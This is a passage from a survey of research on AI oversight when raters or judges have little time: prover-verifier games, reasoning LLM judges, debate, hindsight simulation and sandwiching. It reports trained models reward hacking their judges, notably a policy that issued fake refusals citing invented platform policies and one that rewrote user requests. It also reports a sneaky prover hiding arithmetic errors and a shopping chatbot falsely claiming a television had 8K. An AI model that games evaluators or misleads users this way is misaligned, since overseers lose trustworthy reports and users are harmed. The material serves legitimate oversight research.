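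The team also argues that people in a hurry can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without the article is a realistic imitation of them. This is partly right, but such a model imitates a rater who has no time to read any of the article. Even the hurried QuALITY readers did much better than guessing, so ratings made after a short look at the source would give a reward model some accurate information to learn from.

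Truncating the policy's own copy of the story is harder to defend as a model of hurried feedback, because it has nothing to do with how long raters think. The team said, perhaps rightly, that such truncation is common in training software and that many companies lack the computing power for long texts. It mostly removed the policy's ability to answer correctly, which left persuasion as the easiest way to earn reward.

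The human results still hold for the models that people judged. Arguments optimised for a reader without the story also persuaded people who had three minutes to consult it. This matters wherever raters approve material they have no time to check. However, the size of the effect isn't a good estimate for ordinary RLHF. The corrected run suggests that a model able to learn the right answers may improve a lot with the same kind of reward. The programming result is better evidence about quick checking because its reward was modelled on what evaluators did, but it comes from only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

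Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

### Training answers that a weaker checker can verify

Developers could train models to write answers that are easier to judge quickly, instead of giving judges more time. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They call an answer legible if people can follow it well enough to notice any mistake.

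Training only against the answer key, the strictest possible judge of a final answer, made the solutions less legible. The model got more problems right, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had at most 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on the trained model's.

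To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The verifier is a small model that learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover is a much larger model that is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover should convince it with wrong ones.

Each round starts by training the verifier on the provers' solutions so far. The prover then writes several solutions to each problem in one of its roles, and the verifier scores them. A solution that scores below its group's average gets a reward of −1. For a solution that scores above the average, the reward is its margin over the average if it fits the role, and minus that margin if it doesn't. Among mistakes that score above the average, the more convincing ones therefore get the helpful prover a lower reward. The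 next verifier also trains on the sneaky prover's solutions, so the sneaky prover has to find new ways to mislead it.

The ideal result meets two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an idealised version of the game meets both conditions. Real training only approximates this, but the sneaky prover did need more and more steps to fool successive verifiers.

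Its later mistakes were subtle. In one problem, two friends split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. Each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution incorrectly gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each friend $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each friend owes $75. The remaining steps follow correctly from the wrong quotient, so a reader with 45 seconds could easily miss the error.

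### What hurried people made of the solutions

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, in random order. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and were correct considerably more often. The contractors had no part in the training, so training that helped a small verifier judge solutions also helped people who were short of time.

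Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the legible model at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

The wrong solutions in the main test all came from models whose training did not reward convincing mistakes, and the helpful prover's training discouraged them. In a separate pilot with the sneaky prover, contractors became worse at catching its errors in later rounds. But only ten people took part. They had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue is the more worrying explanation for the decline, since practice should have made people better.

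The same pilot included a version without roles, in which the prover was trained only to get a high score from the verifier. This is closer to ordinary RLHF, where no answer key separates convincing solutions from correct ones. Each round ran until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and the next verifier was trained on the resulting mistakes. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. Legibility for people thus improved when training rewarded correctness as well as convincingness. This limits the method to problems with known answers, unless legibility carries over to other kinds of problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that it does but haven't tested this.

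The verifier's size also mattered. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and led to repetitive nonsense, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed either problem. If they wouldn't, a verifier can stand in for hurried people only when its abilities fall within some range.

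Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and training penalises it for defending a wrong answer especially well. In a test with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the single model could not reason privately before writing its proof. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people could check them faster.

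### AI judges that think for longer

No experiment described so far varied how long the judge behind the training reward could deliberate. This is fairly easy to do with AI judges, because many language models can write out their reasoning before giving a score, and researchers can roughly control its length. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this to compare judges on open-ended requests with no answer key in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

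The strict judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, set to reason at length and score answers from 0 to 9. Smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family were trained to predict its scores, some by giving a number immediately and others by reasoning first. These small judges' scores then served as the reward for training policies, and the strict judge scored the trained policies' answers. The design follows the one Gao and colleagues used to study Goodhart's law, but also varies how much the judges reason.

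The table shows how closely several small judges agreed with the strict one on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how policies trained against them performed.

| Small judge | Average reasoning, in tokens | Agreement with the strict judge | Strict judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | none | 87.8 | Scores fall late in training |
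| The same, with written criteria for each request | none | 89.7 | Scores fall late in training |
| 8 billion parameters, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8 billion parameters, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Better than with low effort |
| 8 billion parameters, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Very high scores |

Every policy trained against an immediate-score judge eventually earned high rewards from that judge while losing the strict judge's approval. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting policy didn't prevent it either.

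Agreement with the strict judge on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of what training would do. Policies learned to exploit the judge with written criteria, even though it agreed with the strict judge slightly more than the high-effort judge did. The effort model had already implied that this could happen. A developer who compares fast and slow ratings only on existing answers could miss such a weakness.

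Reasoning alone didn't stop policies from exploiting a judge. The reasoning judges in the table learned from the strict judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out the training on written reasoning and rewarded judges only for matching the scores, policies exploited these judges as they had exploited the ones that gave immediate scores.

### High scores for fake refusals

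The policies trained with the high-effort judge improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, and the strict judge gave them very high scores. But the best-scoring policy had learned a trick. When asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, praised the refusal as appropriate, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found this strategy in all of them.

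The trick still worked on the strict judge after several rewrites of the judge's instructions, including some aimed at this trick. It also worked on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had played no part in the training and used a different format, comparing two answers side by side. On a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. This placed the policy, an eight-billion-parameter model, above several leading systems of 2025.

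A related policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned another way to win, which was to rewrite the request to include extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 then treated these as the user's requirements and marked the rival answer down for not meeting them.

In this experiment, J_s and J_t were both high by the end, but the answers were useless. More reasoning had made the small judge more like the strict one, including in which bad answers it scored highly. The ranking by effort is therefore real evidence that training against a judge that reasons more can raise a strict judge's scores, but only weak evidence that it improves the answers.

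### Maths with a weaker judge and a critic

An answer key removes this ambiguity. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution's final answer was right, and the answer key played no part in the reward.

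The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, and the policy began slightly below that level. Training against the judge alone raised the policy's accuracy on new problems to a peak of 72.6%, which shows that a judge can train a model to outperform it. After the peak, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall, but they measured it against another model's scores instead of correct answers. The policy began exploiting the judge's mistakes sooner when the judge was weaker.

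Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same policy, which argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts. The solver's reward was the share in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and mostly stayed there. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Stability may be the more useful benefit, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. Giving the solver an extra turn to reply to the critic compensated for a weaker judge.

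The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but kept the critic from explaining some points clearly. Kenton and colleagues think such training will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and others on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

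### How far AI judges resemble people

The prover-verifier game provides the best evidence that a weak AI judge can stand in for a person with limited time. Training a model to write solutions that a small model could check also made them easier for people to check in 45 seconds. The experiment used simple maths problems, and an answer key guided the training.

A weaker judge isn't quite the same as a hurried one. Comparing a small model with a large one is like comparing a novice with an expert when both have as long as they need. The effort levels that Liu and colleagues tested are a better analogy for time pressure, because all three judges had eight billion parameters. But each judge was trained separately, and the low-effort judge may have been weaker partly because it was trained on about 125,000 examples, while the others had about 165,000.

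Longer reasoning is also only one form of longer deliberation. The judges thought more about the answers, but they did no research and did not see the answers' consequences.

AI judges probably resemble reward models more than human raters. Like reward models, the judges in these experiments stayed fixed while the model being trained tried many thousands of answers on them. A person who saw the same invented policy in a dozen answers would become suspicious and might warn colleagues. RLHF loses this safeguard whenever a fixed reward model replaces the person.

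People and AI judges are also fooled by different things. A rushed person may stop halfway through a long answer that an AI judge would read in full. But the person would be hard to fool with a refusal followed by praise for the refusal. Someone who asked for 350 words about good habits would notice within seconds that there was no essay. The researchers likewise discovered the trick by reading the outputs themselves.

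## Ratings on the spot and ratings after the outcome is known

However closely a shopper reads a chatbot's advice about televisions, they may not know until the television arrives whether it has the features the chatbot described. A rating given before then is partly a forecast, based mostly on information from the chatbot. Training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before giving their rating.

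### A false claim about a television

In one of their test conversations, a customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. The chatbot can see a table of features, but the customer can't.

| Option | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's table | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

The last column uses Liang and colleagues' formula for scoring purchases, counting an unspecified resolution as a failure. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

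A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that A and C had 8K resolution. It then recommended B as the cheapest choice and said that B had 8K too. The customer bought B. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C. Until delivery, the customer who bought B had more reason to be pleased, having apparently saved $428. A careful reader might have noticed that the first chatbot contradicted itself, but rereading the conversation would not have revealed B's actual resolution.

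### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s stand for the facts about the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility the customer can expect if the facts are s and they go on to act as someone in state z would. It adds up the rewards from each later step, multiplying them by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. Liang and colleagues define two values that differ only in where s comes from:

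Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is the customer's belief after talking to the chatbot. P(s | w) is the estimate made by a world model, an AI model that predicts outcomes from its own information w.

Suppose the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that B has 8K. The foresight value of buying B is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If the chance is 10% under the world model, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. An honest recommendation of C that the customer finds equally believable also has a foresight value of 0.90, but its hindsight value is close to 1. Immediate ratings based on foresight value would be the same for the lie and the good advice.

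The chatbot's words still affect the hindsight value by influencing what the customer buys, but they no longer affect the estimate of how the purchase turns out, provided the world model doesn't see the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model therefore gives the chatbot no reason to distort the facts. Their argument is convincing for false claims about a given product, but less so for the choice of which product to recommend. If a world model overestimates how well a certain supplement treats colds, training will reward the chatbot for recommending that supplement.

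Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees enough of the consequences will choose almost as if they had seen them all. If the rater sees N steps, the later ones can change the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It shrinks this quickly because the discount gives distant consequences little weight, so a small limit wouldn't reassure someone who cares as much about an injury in the ninth week as about one tomorrow.

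### Training with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot's table could list a feature as present, absent or unspecified.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the world model. As the customer, it talked to the chatbots of two competing stores, decided what to buy, and chose which store had served it better. In the hindsight version, it received some information about how its purchases had turned out before comparing the stores. Each setting had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

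The researchers trained models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that relies on a reward model, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not. The results below are for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction rescaled to a range of −1 to 1.

| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
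| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | With hindsight, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Leaving the store, which scores 0, would have been better for them. Customer satisfaction was still nearly perfect. Training on immediate feedback also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course settings.

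The small world model in the third row was the chatbot's own model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. Most of the improvement remained with it, which supports the claim that hindsight can help without an excellent simulator. But the task was easy, since the simulator mostly had to determine whether a product had a listed feature.

The effects also spread beyond shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after shopping training with immediate feedback, but was 58% after shopping training with hindsight feedback.

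### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each participant needed a product with a particular feature and could ask the chatbot about that feature, ask about prices, or decide whether to buy. They rated the service straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

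| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots were about equally good, with the worse one very slightly ahead. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the better chatbot but not for the worse one, so training changed how informative the ratings were as well as how good the advice was.

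This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to comparing J_s with J_t, because real people rated the same conversation twice and the two chatbots had learned from different kinds of feedback. But it doesn't test longer deliberation. The median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes, and participants received new information between the two ratings rather than more time to think.

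The training feedback also came from a language model instead of people. To check this substitution, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios, and in all ten the majority agreed with the model on which store was better. This is encouraging, but even if the true agreement rate were only about 74%, all ten would match one time in twenty. The main study also used only ten scenarios, with chatbot replies written in advance, so it is better evidence of how people react to misleading advice than of how often each chatbot gives it.

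The tasks were artificial in a way that favoured hindsight. Every customer had one absolute requirement, and a single fact settled whether the product met it. The outcome of real advice often depends partly on luck. A sensible investment can lose money, and a rater who sees only the loss may rate good advice poorly. Simulation could reduce this problem by showing raters several possible outcomes, if the simulator gets their probabilities roughly right.

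### Consequences that people miss

Limited hindsight can miss a mistake about an option the customer didn't choose. In another test conversation, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both option A ($950) and option B ($770) had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only A did. The customer bought A, for a true utility of 0.81. A customer who learns only that A's racks adjust has no reason to rate the chatbot lower, because the mistake was about B. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which gives the rater all the outcome information, and it brought satisfaction and true utility closer together. Outside a simulation, though, people seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

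They may also misread what happened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations in which users had acted on the AI's guidance against their own values, often with signs of regret, were rated thumbs up substantially less often than average. Those in which users had adopted false beliefs because of the AI were rated thumbs up more often than average. In a separate sample, most people who had acted on such beliefs still held them, even when doing so had lost them money or damaged their relationships. The ratings cover whole conversations, and only some users choose to give them, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. The difference is consistent with the idea that a bad outcome lowers a rating only when the person connects it with the advice.

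### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts can misjudge outcomes too. In an earlier study, specialists in language technology scored research ideas from people and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, which took them 103 hours on average. New reviewers scored the finished projects on the same 10-point scales. Neither the researchers nor the new reviewers knew whether an idea came from a person or the AI.

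The AI ideas' average score for effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. The difference in how far the scores fell was statistically significant. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, that final lead wasn't statistically significant.

Different people reviewed the ideas and the finished projects, so some of the overall fall may reflect stricter reviewers, but that wouldn't explain why the AI ideas fell further. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain it either, since reviewers rated the code equally good for both groups. The size of the gap may be out of date, because current models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result is worrying for human ratings because the reviewers were specialists judging work in their own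 field, and the early scores were mostly weak predictors of the later ones.

### Advice followed for weeks

Delayed ratings can also mislead. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group.

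On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings about one point higher than people who hadn't. The same difference appeared in the control group, which had only discussed hobbies. Without that group, a developer could easily have credited the personal advice with a special benefit. The difference may arise because people who follow advice are more motivated or expect to feel better.

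Immediate feedback would have misled in the opposite direction from the shopping study. Straight after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was slightly lower than the control group's, perhaps because talking about problems is less pleasant than talking about hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A chatbot trained on people's mood at the end of a conversation might learn to avoid difficult subjects, even when discussing them does no lasting harm.

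### Asking for the rating again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting delayed ratings during ordinary use. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts users to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini if it concerns a topic such as travel or shopping. When a user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows them the original exchange and prompts them to say whether they would now rate it differently. Users can also share their browsing history from the time in between.

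In a two-week trial, eight people produced 182 conversations and rated 71 of them again, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 and fell in 20 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then heard that the policy had been repealed.

The trial shows that such data can be collected, but it gives little evidence of how far ratings normally fall. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not remain so after correcting for testing five kinds of rating. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the reported p-value is 0.068, which suggests that they came from only a few people. About 69% of the conversations concerned homework, and a matching email doesn't prove that the user had acted on an answer or seen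 a result. Asking people whether they would change a rating may encourage them to do so. If most first ratings were near the top of the scale, random inconsistency would also push the average down.

People sometimes change their minds without learning any new outcome, and how often they do depends on the question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across three to five sessions. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, more often when the considerations were closely balanced. Some gradually based their choices on fewer features of the patients. They may have been getting tired, in which case developers should prefer the early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers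 better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell which explanation is right.

Changing preferences are a problem for hindsight simulation too, because its definitions give each person one fixed set of preferences. They can't represent a customer who gets the 8K television she asked for and decides a month later that she would rather have had a smaller one. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data that could help measure such changes. The data contain 83,024 ratings of people's preferences collected over time, along with their forecasts of some later ratings. About 87% of the participants reported jobs in data annotation or AI training, so the data may describe professional raters better than the public.

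## Helping people judge well in limited time

Developers who can't wait for outcomes or pay for long reviews of every answer can try to help raters judge better in the same few minutes. Most methods give the rater help from an AI, which may be wrong, so the rater has to judge the help as well as the answer. Another approach leaves most ratings as they are and reserves long reviews for answers that seem to need them.

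### Weak judges between a model and an expert

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to test such methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives Cotra's example of testing whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting clinicians or medical journals.

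The weak judges in a sandwiching experiment can be people who are able to do the task. One suggestion from 2021 was to give such people too little time or withhold some of the relevant facts. A judge with too little time is a hurried rater, and the expert can then be a similar person who has an afternoon for the task. Researchers have since used both handicaps. The choice matters because a judge who lacks the facts can't make up for it by thinking longer.

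### Five minutes with an assistant

Bowman and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran an early experiment of this kind. One of their two tasks used the QuALITY reading questions, which require a thorough understanding of a long text. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. In the assisted condition, they could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model that had access to the story. When time ran out, the software submitted whatever answer they had selected.

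| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, five minutes | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% |
| People with the model, five minutes | 76.8% |
| The same people's combined vote | 86.0% |
| Careful readers with no time limit (published estimate) | 93.5% |

With the assistant, people made less than half as many errors in the same amount of time. Participants said the most reliable method was to ask it for a quotation containing the answer and then find the quotation in the story. Even its paraphrases often included something distinctive they could search for, such as a radium gun. It helped less with questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up.

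The figures come from four people answering 100 questions in each condition. A fifth participant scored 89% without help, and the researchers left this person out because the design needs judges weaker than the model. Including this person would have made the unaided average about 57%. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which raters of real AI output don't see.

Bowman's unaided readers had five minutes with the text, but they seem to have scored almost no better than Pang and colleagues' readers, who got 48.2% on QuALITY questions with only 45 seconds of access. The groups aren't directly comparable, since Pang's readers had strong incentives to answer correctly and Bowman's were paid by the hour. Still, on some tasks, even several extra minutes may help little because the reader still can't finish the text.

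### Checking the model or deferring to it

The other task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. People alone scored 57.2%, the model alone scored between 57.2% and 65.6% depending on the prompt, and people with the model scored 75.4%. This looked like good evidence that people could find the mistakes of a model that knew more than they did.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and suggested a less impressive explanation. Participants did best on exam questions where they hadn't consulted the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they could and deferred to the model when they couldn't.

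The assisted participants could have reached their score without catching any of the model's mistakes. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest, which gives the 57% they scored alone. If they take the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and it is right 57% of the time, they score about 76%, almost exactly what the assisted participants got. As the model improves, people following this strategy approve a larger share of its answers without checking them, including the remaining wrong ones.

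The transcripts don't prove that this happened. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if people were questioning the model sensibly.

On the timed reading questions, Recchia and colleagues found no significant link between conversation length and accuracy. They argue that this kind of deference wouldn't have helped there, since nobody knows a fictional story in advance. That seems a little too generous to the original result, because a participant could search the story first and defer if the search failed. By the same arithmetic, this strategy would give 72% accuracy, not far below the 76.8% that participants achieved. The quotations suggest that at least some participants were really checking, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from that.

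### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% the model got alone. Those who also read AI-written arguments for both options got 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

In the main experiment, which gave people far more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. They first gave a probability unaided. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second probability. After about 20 minutes of online research, without AI tools, they gave a third. Half of the participants also received questions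 written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final accuracy was 74% without the guidance and 73% with it, so accepting every GPT-4 answer would have done at least as well as about 16 hours of research per person. When GPT-4 was wrong, the research increased people's confidence in its answer, though by less than when it was right. One participant explained that the AI's answer had to be correct because nothing in the research contradicted it.

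Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, though. If research exposed three in ten wrong answers and never cast doubt on right ones, someone who was 75% confident in an answer should be 81% confident after finding nothing against it. Their confidence would rise by the same amount if the answer was wrong and the research missed the error. The participants did not search well enough to expose many errors, and law and surgery are hard for a layperson to research.

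This experiment suggests that slow approval is not a safe standard. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, approval was, if anything, firmer after 20 minutes than after one. A developer measuring the reversal rate (the share of approved answers that people later reject) on those questions would have found little to worry about.

### Short debates that didn't help

The first trials of debate on QuALITY questions used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers. They had 90 seconds with the full story, and the researchers varied what else was on the screen.

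When workers had only the story, their accuracy was between 63% and 70%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Short quotations chosen to support each answer raised it to between 72% and 74%. Adding an argument for each answer lowered it slightly, to between 68% and 72%. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

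A second trial that year tested whether judges would do better if they also read a counter-argument to each argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) raised the limit to five minutes per judgment and used the better half of a pool of freelance judges. Their answers were correct 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% with opening arguments added, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. These differences weren't statistically significant, but there was no sign of the hoped-for gain.

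### Longer debates that did

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed several things at once in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could see only the excerpts of the story that the debaters chose to reveal. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. Judges could question the debaters, had no time limit, and decided when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score.

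The control condition was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, usually by withholding evidence that would have settled the question and that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

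Haste still caused some of the errors. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could answer their latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in these cases, which would take little extra time and add deliberation where judges may have rushed.

When GPT-4 played the experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used and rarely responded properly to its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who caught dishonest AI consultants more easily than dishonest human ones.

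In a trial published about three months later, AI debaters were good enough to help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo draft each argument 16 times and kept the version that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges, who again could not read the story, answered 88% of questions correctly with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers got 60% right.

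Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, using AI judges. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The debate result is encouraging because training makes models more persuasive whether or not developers intend it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model to win. Debate training raised an AI judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while consultancy training brought no such gain. The judge had learned from human verdicts in the two previous experiments, but no person judged the trained debaters under a time limit.

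### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject more likely to stir strong feelings than the plot of a science-fiction story. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They judged each claim before and after discussing it with AI advocates, spending about 11 minutes per claim.

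Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). The difference in final accuracy between the two was large among people with mainstream views (71.1% against about 56%) but not statistically significant among sceptics. People's stated confidence was also more accurate after debate, with an average squared error of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did after 11 minutes with a single adviser.

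About half of the people who had started out right switched to the wrong answer when a consultant contradicted them, while three-quarters of those who had started out wrong switched to the right answer when a consultant correctly contradicted them. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they were right, even without an opponent, but this advantage was not enough to protect people from a fluent consultant assigned to the wrong side.

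### Whether the judges' time explains the conflict

The trials with the shortest time limits found no benefit from debate, while most of those that allowed more time did. This could mean that debate needs time to work, but the pattern alone doesn't establish it.

| Trial | Judge's time | Could the judge see the source? | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Yes | 68–72% | 72–74%, quotations only |
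| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | Yes | 72% | 75%, quotations only |
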